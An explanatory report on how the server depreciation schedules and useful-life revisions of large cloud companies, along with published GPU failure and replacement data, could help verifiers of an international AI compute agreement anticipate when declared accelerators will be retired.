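# Server depreciation schedules as evidence of when AI chips will be retired

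## What a depreciation schedule is and why a verifier might read one

A depreciation schedule is a company's plan for spreading the cost of a long-lasting asset over the years it expects to use it. A company that buys a server and expects to use it for six years counts a sixth of the price as an expense each year, assuming the server will be worth nothing at the end. The company has to estimate how long the server will be useful, and large listed companies publish this estimate in their accounts. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, the "hyperscalers" that run the largest cloud data centers, own a large share of the world's AI chips. Their accounts therefore show how long they expect to keep those chips, or at least the servers that hold them.

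Suppose a party to an international agreement on AI has given a list of its AI chips to a verifier checking its compliance. Chips break and owners replace them, so the list will be wrong within a year or two. The verifier might read a depreciation schedule for evidence, beyond what the party says at the time, of when the chips on the list should be leaving service.

### The declaration and how it goes stale

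An agreement that limits AI development by limiting computing power needs someone to count the chips. The relevant chips are accelerators, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, which are built for the heavy parallel arithmetic of AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition of states that would locate existing accelerators, track new ones and monitor their use. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a hypothetical agreement that would require states to report the existence, location, specifications and unique identifiers of cutting-edge AI chips to an international organization, and to update the report regularly. Here, "declaration" means a report of this kind.

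Updating the list is the hard part. Suppose a party declares 100,000 accelerators, all installed in 2026, and in 2031 removes 40,000 of them from the list as retired. (Retirement here means permanent removal from the owner's service, whether the owner then stores, sells or destroys the chip.) This is routine if owners usually keep such chips for five years. But if they usually keep them for eight, the verifier has a reason to ask where 40,000 working chips went, because a chip removed from the list can keep running in an undeclared building. A party that never removes anything leaves the verifier with an inflated count of its computing power, and the outdated entries could hide the fact that some chips have been secretly moved.

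Inspectors can visit a site to check whether chips are in use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that accelerators need server racks, cooling and networking to operate, so a pile of them on a table is not in use. But a visit only establishes the state of the chips on that day. The verifier also needs an expectation about the next year, to judge which changes to a declaration are odd enough to justify a visit. A figure that the owner produced earlier, for a different audience and purpose, could help to supply that expectation.

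### How the arithmetic works

Capital spending is money a company spends on long-lasting assets. When a company buys an accelerator, it records the price as an asset and then moves part of that price into expenses each year, which is called depreciation. The asset's useful life is the period over which the company does this, and its book value is the part of the price not yet expensed.

Most of what follows concerns the straight-line method, under which the charge is the same every year:

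annual charge = (cost − expected resale value) ÷ useful life

book value = cost − all charges so far

Suppose a company puts $12 billion of accelerators into service and expects them to have no resale value at the end. The annual depreciation charge is $3 billion over four years or $2 billion over six. The chips and the cash spent on them are the same either way, but the six-year estimate makes annual profit before tax $1 billion higher for the first four years.

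Now suppose the company picks six years and after two of them decides that five would have been right. It has charged $4 billion, so $8 billion remains. It spreads that $8 billion over the remaining three years, at about $2.67 billion a year, and leaves the charges for the first two years unchanged. If it had chosen five years at the start, it would have charged $2.4 billion every year. The extra $0.27 billion or so in each remaining year makes up for the $0.8 billion it undercharged in the first two.

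| Year | Four-year life: charge / book value at year-end | Six-year life: charge / book value at year-end | Six years cut to five after year 2: charge / book value at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 / 9.00 | 2.00 / 10.00 | 2.00 / 10.00 |
| 2 | 3.00 / 6.00 | 2.00 / 8.00 | 2.00 / 8.00 |
| 3 | 3.00 / 3.00 | 2.00 / 6.00 | 2.67 / 5.33 |
| 4 | 3.00 / 0 | 2.00 / 4.00 | 2.67 / 2.67 |
| 5 | 0 / 0 | 2.00 / 2.00 | 2.67 / 0 |
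| 6 | 0 / 0 | 2.00 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

*Billions of dollars, for accelerators that cost $12 billion and have no resale value.*

Every column of charges adds up to $12 billion. The choice of useful life moves expense between years and never changes the total.

### Where the numbers appear

Companies listed in the United States file an annual report, Form 10-K, and a shorter quarterly report, Form 10-Q, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Information about depreciation is spread across several parts of these reports. Alphabet's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2026), which covers 2025, is a typical example.

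| Item | Place in the 10-K | Alphabet, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | Cash flow statement, as purchases of property and equipment; also management's discussion (Item 7) | $91.4 billion |
| Depreciation for the year | Cash flow statement, as an adjustment to net income; also management's discussion (Item 7) | $21.1 billion |
| Book value | Balance sheet, as property and equipment, net | $246.6 billion |
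| Original cost of assets in service | Note 7 | $266.5 billion |
| Accumulated depreciation | Note 7 | $98.5 billion |
| Assets not yet in service | Note 7 | $78.6 billion |
| Useful life | Note 1 | Generally six years for servers and network equipment |

Alphabet's income statement includes depreciation in the cost of revenues, research and development, and other headings rather than listing it separately. The total appears in management's discussion of capital spending and in the cash flow statement, where the company adds it back because the charge used no cash that year. Each year's depreciation is much smaller than that year's capital spending because Alphabet's purchases have been growing fast and the charge comes largely from earlier years, when it bought less.

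Alphabet gives a single useful life of six years for servers and network equipment together. It reports that these make up about 60% of its technical infrastructure, which works out to roughly $122 billion at original cost. The rest is data center land, buildings and related assets. Neither the six-year life nor the $122 billion separates accelerators from ordinary servers or from the switches that connect them, so a verifier can't tell from the note whether Alphabet replaces its TPUs sooner than its network equipment.

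The quarterly report is less detailed. Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter to June 2026 gives unaudited figures for book value ($321.2 billion) and for six months of purchases ($80.6 billion) and depreciation ($13.6 billion). It refers readers to the 10-K for most accounting policies, including the useful life of servers. Some accelerators are not in the property accounts at all, because Alphabet now sells TPU systems to customers and holds the units awaiting sale as inventory, which companies do not depreciate.

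### What the rules require

American companies follow standards set by the Financial Accounting Standards Board, and the one that governs depreciation is ASC 360. The accounting firm PwC's guide to the standards quotes the central phrase, that depreciation is "a process of allocation, not of valuation." An accelerator's book value is the part of its cost that the owner has not yet recorded as an expense, not an estimate of what the chip would sell for. A company is not allowed to pause depreciation merely because the market price has stayed above the book value.

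According to PwC, ASC 360 does not explicitly require companies to evaluate the useful lives of tangible assets every reporting period, though the firm believes they should reassess them whenever events call for it. The one firm trigger is committing to a plan to abandon an asset early, which requires the company to speed up depreciation to match the shorter period of use. In principle, then, a company could keep a six-year schedule after its data center operators have come to doubt it, but should not keep it after committing to scrap the servers sooner.

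When a company changes its estimate, ASC 250 applies. The change affects the current period and later ones, and the company may not restate earlier accounts, as BDO's *Accounting Changes and Error Corrections* explains. The passage of the standard that PwC reproduces requires a company to disclose the effect of such a change on income and earnings per share, and it lists a change in the service lives of depreciable assets as an example. A company must also describe a change that has no material effect yet if a material effect is reasonably certain later. Meta (2025), for instance, told investors that a longer life for certain servers and network assets would lower its depreciation for the year by about $2.9 billion. The eventual effect, according to Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*, was $2.59 billion of extra net income, or $1.00 a share. These disclosures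 help a verifier because they make a large revision hard to hide, but they cover earnings, and a company can make them without naming any chip model.

Companies in many other countries follow international standards instead. *International Accounting Standard 16 Property, Plant and Equipment* (IAS 16), from the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), defines an asset's useful life as either the period over which the owner expects to have it available for use or the number of units the owner expects to get from it. The owner must consider expected usage, wear and tear, obsolescence and legal limits such as the end of a lease. The owner must also review the estimate at least once every financial year, which is stricter than the American rule.

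IAS 16 defines an asset's useful life in terms of its expected use to the company that owns it. This can be shorter than the asset's economic life, roughly the time for which running it is worth the cost to anybody, because a company may have a policy of disposing of equipment after a set time. The standard also requires companies to depreciate separately any part whose cost is significant relative to the whole, and gives the example of an aircraft's airframe and engines. The accelerators in a server seem to be good candidates for the same treatment. However, parts that share a useful life and a depreciation method can be grouped, so a company that expects its accelerators and servers to last equally long need not separate them.

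### A forecast, not a retirement date

Neither set of rules requires an owner to switch a machine off when its useful life ends. In the four-year column of the table above, the book value is zero after year four and the charges stop. If the owner then runs the accelerators for another three years, the yearly depreciation does not show it. PwC notes that companies often keep a fully depreciated asset on the books at its original cost, with equal accumulated depreciation set against it, until they sell or physically dispose of it. The chips would still be included in the gross figure in a note like Alphabet's, but would add nothing to the net figure on the balance sheet.

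Depreciation can also continue after a chip stops running. Under IAS 16, it continues while an asset sits idle, and even after its owner has retired it from active use, unless the asset is already fully depreciated or the owner has classified it as held for sale. A continuing charge therefore doesn't prove that a chip is running. Depreciation begins when an asset is ready for its intended use, which may be before anyone has work for it. Alphabet warns that months or years can pass between buying an asset and placing it in service, so a verifier who counts six years from purchase would expect retirement too early even if the company's estimate were perfect.

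Equipment can also stay in use after its depreciation schedule ends, because the owner may resell it. In a worked example from PwC, a company buys equipment for $32,000 and expects to sell it for $2,000 after ten years, so it records $3,000 of depreciation a year. After four years the book value is $20,000. The company then changes its products and decides to use the equipment for only twelve more months, after which it expects to sell it for $5,000. It must therefore depreciate the remaining $15,000 in that single year. The equipment had six years of economic life left at the time of the decision, so it has five left when it is sold. If the equipment were AI accelerators, the revised schedule would correctly predict when they leave their first owner, but verifiers of an agreement that limits computing power would still have to account for all of them.

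A verifier might read depreciation schedules mainly because they draw on information that outsiders lack. Alphabet reports that it sets the lives of its technical infrastructure from the past performance of its assets, expected advances in technology and its own plans for future deployment. An outsider has little access to the performance data and none to the deployment plans. An auditor also reviews the estimate, though perhaps not very stringently. Ernst & Young evaluated management's significant estimates as part of its audit of Alphabet's 2025 accounts, but the one matter it singled out as especially challenging was the company's exposure to legal claims and investigations. A useful life is thus a well-informed company's forecast of how long it will want its equipment, averaged over a mixed stock.

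IAS 16 encourages but does not require companies to disclose the information a verifier would want most: the original cost of fully depreciated equipment still in use, and the book value of equipment that is temporarily idle or that they have retired from active use but not classified as held for sale. In 2009 the committee that interprets the international standards recommended a review of all such encouraged disclosures, to either make them compulsory or drop them, but these remain optional. Alphabet, which reports under American rules, lists none of these figures in its table of property and equipment.

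## What the cloud companies have reported since 2020

The companies publish their useful-life estimates in their annual reports, so a verifier can track them from year to year. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, notes that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle have all lengthened their estimates for servers and network equipment, most of them more than once, from three or four years to five or six. Elder, in *Big tech's $680bn buy-now-book-later problem*, says the increases began in 2020 and finds one exception, in 2025, when Amazon shortened its estimate for part of its equipment.

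### The changes since 2022

The Stack's *Meta extends server life again* reports the two steps Meta took in 2022. Hudson Labs' *Microsoft Extended Server Useful Life From 4 to 6 Years* reproduces Microsoft's explanation of its change that year, and Elder reports the effect of Alphabet's change. The other rows come from the companies' own reports.

| Company | Effective | Old life (years) | New life (years) | Assets covered | Reason or profit effect disclosed |
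|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Second quarter of 2022 | 4 | 4.5 | Servers | – |
| Microsoft | July 2022 | 4 | 6 | Servers and network equipment | Software had made the equipment more efficient to operate, and technology had advanced |
| Meta | Fourth quarter of 2022 | 4.5 | 5 | Servers | – |
| Alphabet | 2023 | One or two years less | 6 | Data center equipment | About $3 billion more earnings in 2023 |
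| Amazon | January 2024 | 5 | 6 | Servers | $3.2 billion less depreciation and $2.5 billion more net income in 2024 |
| Amazon | January 2025 | 6 | 5 | A "subset" of servers and networking equipment | Faster technology development, especially in AI; $1.4 billion more depreciation and $1.0 billion less net income in 2025 |
| Meta | January 2025 | 4 to 5 | 5.5 | Most servers and network assets | $2.92 billion less depreciation and $2.59 billion more net income in 2025 |
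| Microsoft | July 2026 | 15 | 25 | Data center and office buildings | Operating history and expected use; minimal benefit to operating income in fiscal 2027 |

These changes pushed back the date on which a verifier would expect a given server to be retired. Suppose all of Meta's changes applied to a server it installed in January 2021. On a four-year life, the server was due to retire in January 2025. Meta's two changes in 2022 moved that date to July 2025 and then to January 2026. In January 2025, when the server was originally due to retire, Meta moved the date again, to July 2026. Microsoft made a single, larger change, which moved the expected retirement of a server installed in July 2021 from July 2025 to July 2027. If either company had put these dates in a declaration, it would have had to correct them for reasons unrelated to evasion.

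The companies' reasons are too general to help much with predicting the next revision. Microsoft cited "advances in technology" when it lengthened its estimate, and Amazon cited an "increased pace of technology development" when it shortened one. Both can be right, because better data center software can keep old servers productive while better chips make the same servers less worth keeping. A verifier who knows only that technology is advancing can't tell which effect will be larger at a particular company.

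The companies also calculate the profit effects on different bases, so the figures are not directly comparable. Meta's $2.92 billion, which Hudson Labs quotes from the company's annual report for 2025, counts only equipment in service at the end of 2024. Amazon's $1.4 billion also counts equipment bought during 2025. Amazon's earlier estimate of about $0.7 billion is the better comparison with Meta's figure, because it covered only equipment Amazon already owned.

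An extension also helps profit less as time passes. Suppose Microsoft bought $12 million of servers in July 2019 and depreciated them over four years. By July 2022 it would have had $3 million left to charge, all in fiscal 2023. Moving to six years spreads that $3 million over three years. The fiscal 2023 charge falls to $1 million, but fiscal 2024 has a charge of $1 million where it would have had none. This may be why Microsoft reported, in the passages that Hudson Labs reproduces, that its cloud gross margin (the share of revenue left after direct costs) fell slightly in fiscal 2024 but would have risen slightly without the change.

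### Amazon's reversal

Amazon partly reversed course after only twelve months of depreciating its servers over six years. It said in its annual report for 2024 that it had completed a new study of its servers and networking equipment in the fourth quarter and would depreciate a subset of them over five years from January 1, 2025. It expected the change to lower 2025 operating income by about $0.7 billion, counting only equipment it held at the end of 2024, and noted that it would keep buying similar equipment. With new purchases included, the change added $1.4 billion of depreciation in 2025, or $0.10 a share after tax, according to Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* for that year.

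In the same paragraph, Amazon reported a separate decision, made during 2024 and mostly in the fourth quarter, to retire some servers and networking equipment early. It recorded about $920 million of accelerated depreciation and related charges for that quarter and expected about $600 million more in 2025. It attributed both decisions to the faster development of technology, particularly AI.

The cut from six years to five is a forecast that Amazon could revise again. With the early retirements, Amazon committed to taking particular machines out of service, and expected to do so soon after the announcement. These retirements were small, with the two charges adding up to about $1.5 billion. If the machines were halfway through their lives and the charges equaled their remaining book value, the machines had cost Amazon about $3 billion when new, which is less than 3% of the $113 billion that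 all its servers and networking equipment had cost. Since the charges were to continue into 2025, Amazon probably expected to keep some of these machines running for part of that year.

Cooper treats the episode as an example of how accounting corrects itself. A company that overestimates how long its equipment will last must eventually either record higher depreciation or take a loss when it retires the equipment early, and it has to explain either one to investors. He adds that the charge does not prove that Amazon's earlier estimates were wrong. That seems fair, since a six-year estimate made in 2023 could have been reasonable then and out of date a year later. But a verifier needs the estimate to stay accurate for as long as the machines are on the list.

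Amazon's third change that winter instead lengthened the life of certain heavy equipment from ten years to thirteen. The company expected this to add about $0.9 billion to operating income in 2025, more than the $0.7 billion it expected to lose on the server subset. The gain went to its North American and international retail segments, while the server changes mainly affected its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). An investor would therefore have had a better chance of noticing the server change in AWS's results than in the company's total profit.

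### Which machines Amazon meant

Amazon does not say which chips, server generations or sites the subset includes, or what it cost. But the two estimates of the effect on profit, $0.7 billion and $1.4 billion, allow a rough calculation of the subset's size.

Suppose some equipment cost *C*, is *a* years old and is on a six-year straight-line schedule with no resale value. Its book value is *C* × (6 − *a*) ÷ 6. If the owner cuts the life to five years, it must charge that amount over 5 − *a* years instead of 6 − *a*, and the annual charge goes up by:

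*C* ÷ [6 × (5 − *a*)]

For the equipment Amazon already held, the increase was about $0.7 billion. This implies that the equipment originally cost $21 billion if it was new on average, $17 billion if it was a year old and $13 billion if it was two years old. Amazon (2026) reports that all the servers and networking equipment it held at the end of 2024 had cost $113.2 billion, so this subset would have been 11% to 19% of the total.

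The rest of the $1.4 billion, about $0.7 billion, must come from equipment bought during 2025. Depreciating a machine over five years instead of six adds a thirtieth of its price to the annual expense. If Amazon bought evenly through the year, the average new machine was in service for six months and added a sixtieth of its price, which implies purchases of about $42 billion. The total cost of Amazon's servers and networking equipment rose by $59.3 billion that year, to $172.5 billion.

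On these assumptions, the five-year subset grew from less than a fifth of the stock to about a third in one year, and probably made up more than half of Amazon's purchases. Rounding in Amazon's figures could move the $42 billion estimate by about $6 billion in either direction, and the true amount was larger if most purchases came late in the year.

A class of equipment that grows this fast, and whose shorter life Amazon attributes to AI, probably consists largely of AI servers. But the same totals would also fit a class that included the switches and ordinary servers installed alongside Amazon's accelerators, or one that left out some accelerator models.

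The machines that Amazon retired early are even harder to identify. They may not have belonged to the subset, and they may not have contained accelerators at all, because a company short of power and space for new AI servers could make room by removing old ordinary ones. Amazon also does not report how many machines it retired, how old they were, or whether it sold, stored or destroyed them. A verifier trying to match the $920 million charge to entries removed from a declaration would have only a date and an amount of money, which are not enough to confirm the match.

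### Why Amazon and Meta moved in opposite directions

Meta announced its extension to 5.5 years on January 29, 2025, and Amazon reported its cut to five years in the annual report it filed on February 7. Both changes applied from the start of 2025. The companies were assessing the same chip market at almost the same time, so they are unlikely to have differed because one had newer information.

Meta and Amazon changed their estimates in opposite directions, but the estimates ended up closer together. Meta had been depreciating its servers over four to five years and Amazon over six. Afterwards Meta used 5.5 years for most of its equipment, while Amazon used five for the subset and kept up to six for the rest. Meta was catching up with an extension that Amazon had made a year before, and most of Amazon's equipment, by the estimate above, still had a longer estimated life than Meta's.

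The companies' businesses also differ, and Cooper points out that owners with different replacement plans can properly give the same machine different lives. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, notes that Meta does not rent computing power to outsiders. Meta can decide for itself which of its own tasks are good enough for an old chip. Amazon does rent to outsiders, and its customers can ask for the newest chips or take their work to another cloud. Renting to outsiders may push an owner toward earlier replacement, but it evidently does not force a shorter estimate. Microsoft and Alphabet also rent out computing power, and neither has followed Amazon. Alphabet still reported six years for 2025, and Microsoft's range still reached six in June 2026.

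Amazon and Meta may have been describing different machines. Amazon singled out equipment that AI was making obsolete sooner, while Meta set one useful life for most of its servers. If Meta's accelerators stay useful for five years and its other servers for six, 5.5 years could be an accurate average without being right for either group. Meta could then agree with Amazon about AI servers without its accounts showing it, and it does not publish the breakdown that would settle this. Cooper also notes that different expected resale values may make the gap between two companies' annual depreciation charges smaller than the gap between their useful lives suggests.

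According to The Star's *Meta accounting move on AI servers to boost profit this year* (2025), the change was worth almost 4% of Meta's estimated pre-tax profit for the year, and critics have cited the contrast with Amazon as evidence that managers choose whichever server lives suit them. The contrast is weak evidence for this, because different starting points and different equipment could also produce it, but it isn't evidence of good faith either. Meta announced the change in a note to its results, which said it had completed an assessment but did not explain what the assessment had found.

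Verifiers could compare each company's declarations with that company's own estimates and past behavior. If Amazon removes an accelerator after five years and Meta keeps a similar one for six, an industry average would make one look early and the other late, even though neither has necessarily done anything unusual.

### The lives now in use

| Company | Latest annual report | Useful life of servers and network equipment | What an outsider cannot tell |
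|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 2025 | Five to six years | Which equipment has five years |
| Alphabet | 2025 | Generally six years | Whether TPUs leave sooner than switches or ordinary servers |
| Meta | 2025 | 5.5 years for most | Which equipment is outside "most", and its life |
| Microsoft | Year to June 2026 | Two to six years | Where accelerators fall in the range |

None of the four companies gives a separate life for accelerators. Amazon comes closest, because it assigns a shorter life to a subset of its equipment and mentions AI as a reason. American accounting rules allow this omission because, as Cooper explains, they lack the international requirement to depreciate significant parts of an asset separately. An owner can therefore put an AI server on one schedule even if it expects to replace the accelerators before the racks, power supplies and cables.

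Microsoft's range is the least informative of the four. A verifier who applied it literally to a server installed in 2026 would expect retirement between 2028 and 2032. Microsoft's other figures narrow this a little. Its servers, network equipment and software had cost $132.8 billion in June 2025 and $215.9 billion a year later, an average of about $174 billion. Depreciating all of that over two years would come to around $87 billion a year, but Microsoft's depreciation on all its property, including buildings, was $34.3 billion in fiscal 2026. The comparison is inexact because some of the equipment was fully depreciated or not yet in service, but two-year lives can hardly apply to most of it. The figures are too coarse to distinguish a four-year life for accelerators from a six-year one.

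The two-year end of the range may reflect lease terms rather than a judgment about obsolescence. Microsoft depreciates equipment over its estimated useful life or the term of its lease, whichever is shorter. A leased server can have a short schedule because its lease ends early, and another company may keep using it afterwards.

Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, also did not separate accelerators from ordinary processors when she presented the company's results in July 2026. She reported that about two thirds of the quarter's $41 billion of capital spending went on "short-lived assets", primarily CPUs and GPUs. She also announced that Microsoft would extend the useful life of its buildings from 15 years to 25 from the start of fiscal 2027. That change is not evidence of how long Microsoft expects to keep the chips inside those buildings.

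Microsoft's increase in the estimated life of its buildings from 15 years to 25 affects its reported capital spending, which outsiders might use to estimate how many chips it is buying. Accounting rules treat some long leases much like purchases, and one test is how much of the building's life the lease covers. With a longer estimated life, the same lease covers a smaller share. Hood told investors that more of Microsoft's future data center leases would therefore fall outside capital spending, and that the company now expected capital spending of about $175 billion for calendar 2026, although its investment plans had not otherwise changed. A fall in reported capital spending after the change may therefore reflect how leases are classified rather than fewer accelerator purchases.

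Amazon confirms that its property totals include fully depreciated assets, so the $172.5 billion for servers and networking may include some machines kept past the end of their depreciation schedules. It does not disclose what share of the figure they make up.

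## Four different lifetimes of a chip, and what failure data show

A chip's lifespan depends on how it is defined. According to *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025), OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in November 2025 that the company's place among frontier developers depended on how long top-end chips last, which might be three years or more than five. A chip's life in this sense can end when it breaks down or when it falls too far behind newer chips, and the two can happen years apart. A depreciation schedule measures neither directly. A verifier needs to distinguish four lifetimes.

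| Lifetime | Definition | Who knows it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful life | The accounting estimate of how long an asset will serve its present owner, over which the owner spreads its cost | The owner's finance staff, and anyone who reads the accounts | A date on the schedule, which the owner can move |
| Physical life | The time until hardware fails beyond worthwhile repair | Nobody in advance, though operators and manufacturers can estimate it from failure records | Breakdown, once repair costs too much or spare parts run out |
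| Economic life | The time during which running the hardware is worth more than the best use of the power, space and money it ties up | The owner, roughly; outsiders can only infer it from prices | Better chips, dearer power or weaker demand |
| Service life | The time for which an owner actually keeps the hardware in operation | The owner's data center staff, once it is over | The owner's decision, or breakdown |

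The verifier wants to know a chip's service life, and the useful life is a forecast of it. The service life cannot exceed the physical life, but it can exceed the economic life, because an owner can keep running a chip at a loss, for example to honor a contract.

Economic life also depends on where the chip is. An old GPU in a data center with no spare power takes electricity that a newer one could put to better use, but in a half-empty building it might be worth running for years longer. Suppose an owner depreciates a GPU over six years, finds after five that a newer chip would earn more from the same power, and unplugs the old one six months later. The useful life was six years, the economic life at that site was five, and the service life was five and a half. If the GPU could have run for ten years before breaking down, someone else could still use it for four and a half.

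### What counts as retirement

Retirement ends a chip's service life with its owner, but a retired chip that is stored or sold may still work. Redeployment means moving working hardware to another task or site under the same owner, so it isn't retirement.

These differences affect a declaration, which covers the chips a party holds and where they are, including chips that aren't running. If the owner moves a chip to another site, the location in its entry changes. If the owner stores it, its status changes, but it should stay on the list because the owner can put it back in a rack. A sale moves the entry to another holder, and only destruction justifies deleting it.

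A fully depreciated GPU that still serves customers is an easy case for these definitions. It has outlived its useful life but none of the other three lifetimes, so the declaration should not change.

A working GPU that its owner unplugs to free power is harder to classify. Its economic life at that site has ended, but it still has physical life left. If the owner plans to reinstall it when another building gets power, the GPU is in storage and its service life continues. Otherwise, the owner has retired it. A verifier can't check the owner's plans, so the safer rule is to keep the GPU on the list as stored until the party accounts for its sale or destruction.

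Moving a GPU from training models to inference (running finished models for users) is redeployment. It doesn't change the total number of chips or end any of the four lifetimes. But an agreement that restricts training might require parties to declare each chip's use, and they would then have to update the GPU's entry. The owner could also move the GPU back to training.

Suppose a company sells a server abroad four years into a six-year depreciation schedule. Its service life with the first owner was four years. The buyer starts a new service life and a new depreciation schedule, while the server's physical life continues. The seller's country is right to remove the accelerators from its declaration, but the world has as many working accelerators as before. If the buyer's country is outside the agreement, no country declares them any longer.

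The last case is a chassis that stays in place while its boards change, as happened on a large scale in Titan, a supercomputer that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran from 2012 to 2019. Titan had 18,688 nodes with one Nvidia GPU each. *Scalable Structural Estimation of Networked Infrastructure* (2026) analyzes its replacement records by node, treating each node as a fixed place for a GPU. In *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data*, Min, Hong and colleagues (2023) follow more than 30,000 individual GPUs by serial number. A declaration that listed only nodes would have shown the same 18,688 entries for seven years while over 11,000 additional GPUs passed through the machine. A verifier therefore needs the serial number of each accelerator as well as that of the box that holds it.

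### Where the 9% failure rate comes from

If accelerators wore out in three or four years, a verifier could expect owners to remove them early, whatever their depreciation schedule. In *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, Shilov reports an unnamed Google architect's estimate of one to three years. He also gives an annual failure rate of about 9% for Nvidia's H100, a figure with a traceable source.

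The data behind the 9% come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), in which Meta describes training a large language model on 16,384 H100s. Over 54 days the job stopped unexpectedly 419 times. Meta attributed 148 of these interruptions to faulty GPUs and 72 to the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) packaged with them. Scaling the two together to a year gives:

(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 9%

The paper lists 148 as 30.1% of the total, but it is 35.3% of 419. The counts in the table add up to 419, so the percentage is probably wrong. Shilov multiplies the annual failure rate by three to get about 27% over three years, and thinks GPUs probably fail more often after their first year.

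Meta's 9% is a rate of interruptions to a job, so it doesn't measure how long chips physically last. Thousands of GPUs were working in step, so an error on one could force the whole job to restart. Meta needed significant manual intervention only three times in the 54 days, and automation handled the other interruptions. Some GPUs may still have been faulty, because an automated system can switch to a spare server and leave the faulty one for a technician. Meta did not report how many GPUs it had to discard.

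Other operators' records show that training interruptions are only loosely related to chip deaths. *Leto* (2026) separates failures after which training can resume on the same hardware from failures that require a reset, repair or replacement. It cites 19 large training jobs at ByteDance in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures, and a study of 256 GPUs in which restarting resolved 73%. That range is too wide to estimate how many chips died from the number of interruptions Meta reported. Some of the failures that a restart doesn't fix also require only a GPU reset.

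One bad machine can also cause many interruptions. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a later Meta run on about 32,000 GPUs. Staff traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers. The run had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, of which HBM caused 22.9% and faulty GPU computation 7.4%. If each server held eight GPUs, those two causes produced interruptions at an annual rate of about 3% of GPUs, a third of the rate in the Llama 3 run. Meta credits the fall in computation faults to work on specific failure modes and to aggressively isolating faulty GPUs. Because an operator can cut the rate this much by managing its machines differently, the rate is a poor measure of how fast chips wear out.

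Even a GPU that really is faulty can stay in service. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026) reports on a node that lost contact with a GPU three times in ten months. It suggests several remedies short of retirement for such nodes, such as lowering the clock speed or assigning short jobs that are easy to repeat. The end of a machine's physical life therefore depends partly on whether its operator thinks it is worth the trouble of keeping.

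### Errors and replacements on Delta

Replacements are better evidence of a chip's physical life than interruptions are, but operators seldom publish replacement data. Delta, a system at the University of Illinois that serves researchers across the United States, is an exception. In *Story of Two GPUs*, Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025) studied 448 of its A100s over 895 days and 608 of its H100s over 146 days.

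The A100s logged 14,821 critical errors, and staff replaced four of them, all because they would not boot. That is one replacement for every 3,700 errors or so. The H100s logged 1,821 errors and staff replaced two, after memory errors that the chips could not repair. The annual replacement rates are:

A100: 4 ÷ 448 × 365 ÷ 895 ≈ 0.4%

H100: 2 ÷ 608 × 365 ÷ 146 ≈ 0.8%

These figures are based on very few events. With only two replacements, the true H100 rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 3% a year, though even 3% is well below 9%.

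Most of the errors on both kinds of chip were memory-management errors, which a bug in a user's program can cause on working hardware. A single GPU can also badly distort error counts. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier analysis of Delta that included the system's testing period, recorded 38,905 memory errors that the hardware had failed to contain, 99% of them from one GPU.

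Delta's replacement rates could be lower than those of a commercial AI cluster. Its GPUs were liquid-cooled and ran at about 40°C on average, with utilization of 51% for the A100s and 41% for the H100s. The main study also excludes the testing period, when staff replaced defective hardware. If a party declares its chips on delivery, its list would include chips that later fail in testing.

Engineers often describe failure rates with a "bathtub curve", which starts high as defective parts fail, stays low for a long time, then rises as the remaining parts wear out. Cui and colleagues found the first two phases. The average time between errors across the system was about ten times longer in normal operation than in testing, and the error rate showed no clear trend during normal operation. Their data contain no sign of wear-out, but the A100s had been in operation for only two and a half years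 when the study ended.

The H100s have a weakness in their memory that might matter later. Each has 96 GB of memory, compared with the A100's 40 GB, and uncorrectable memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent per GPU. Both chips can replace up to 512 faulty rows of memory with spare ones. This repair failed eight times on the H100s in 146 days, but never on the A100s in 895 days. If more H100s run out of usable spare rows as they age, more of the GPUs will need replacing.

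### Titan's seven years

Titan is the best-documented case of GPUs running for longer than five years, although its chips date from 2012. At first they had about one failure a week, where Oak Ridge had expected one a day. Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues report in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* that failures began to rise in July 2015. At the peak, after three and a half years of service, Titan was losing an average of 12 nodes a day, a rate that would have affected 23% of the machine over a whole year.

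Oak Ridge, Nvidia and the manufacturer Cray traced the failures to a manufacturing fault on the card that carried the GPU. The fault worsened with heat and age, but the GPU chip itself was sound. Technicians could not easily repair the card, so they had to replace the whole unit. Nvidia had stopped making these units, and Oak Ridge had to rely on those that could still be found or made. By July 2017 it had replaced 9,500 GPUs, about half the total. Nvidia chose which ones to replace using a model based on age, position and exposure to heat, which at the peak correctly predicted over 90% of failures.

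Many of the GPUs that Oak Ridge removed had therefore not yet failed, which complicates any estimate of how long they would have lasted. Ostrouchov and colleagues (2020), in *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, dealt with this by using survival analysis on more than 100,000 GPU-years of operation. One of their methods, the Kaplan-Meier estimate, multiplies together the shares that survive each successive failure time:

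*S*(*t*) = product of (1 − failures ÷ GPUs still under observation), over all failure times up to *t*

If 10 of 100 GPUs fail in year four, 90% survive that year. If the owner then removes 40 working GPUs and 5 of the remaining 50 fail in year five, 90% of those 50 survive that year. The estimated chance of surviving both years is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Counting 15 failures out of 100 would give 85%, because it treats the 40 removed GPUs as if they had survived year five.

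The method assumes that the GPUs removed early were no more likely to fail than the others. But Oak Ridge removed the ones it thought most likely to fail, so survival estimates from Titan may be somewhat too high.

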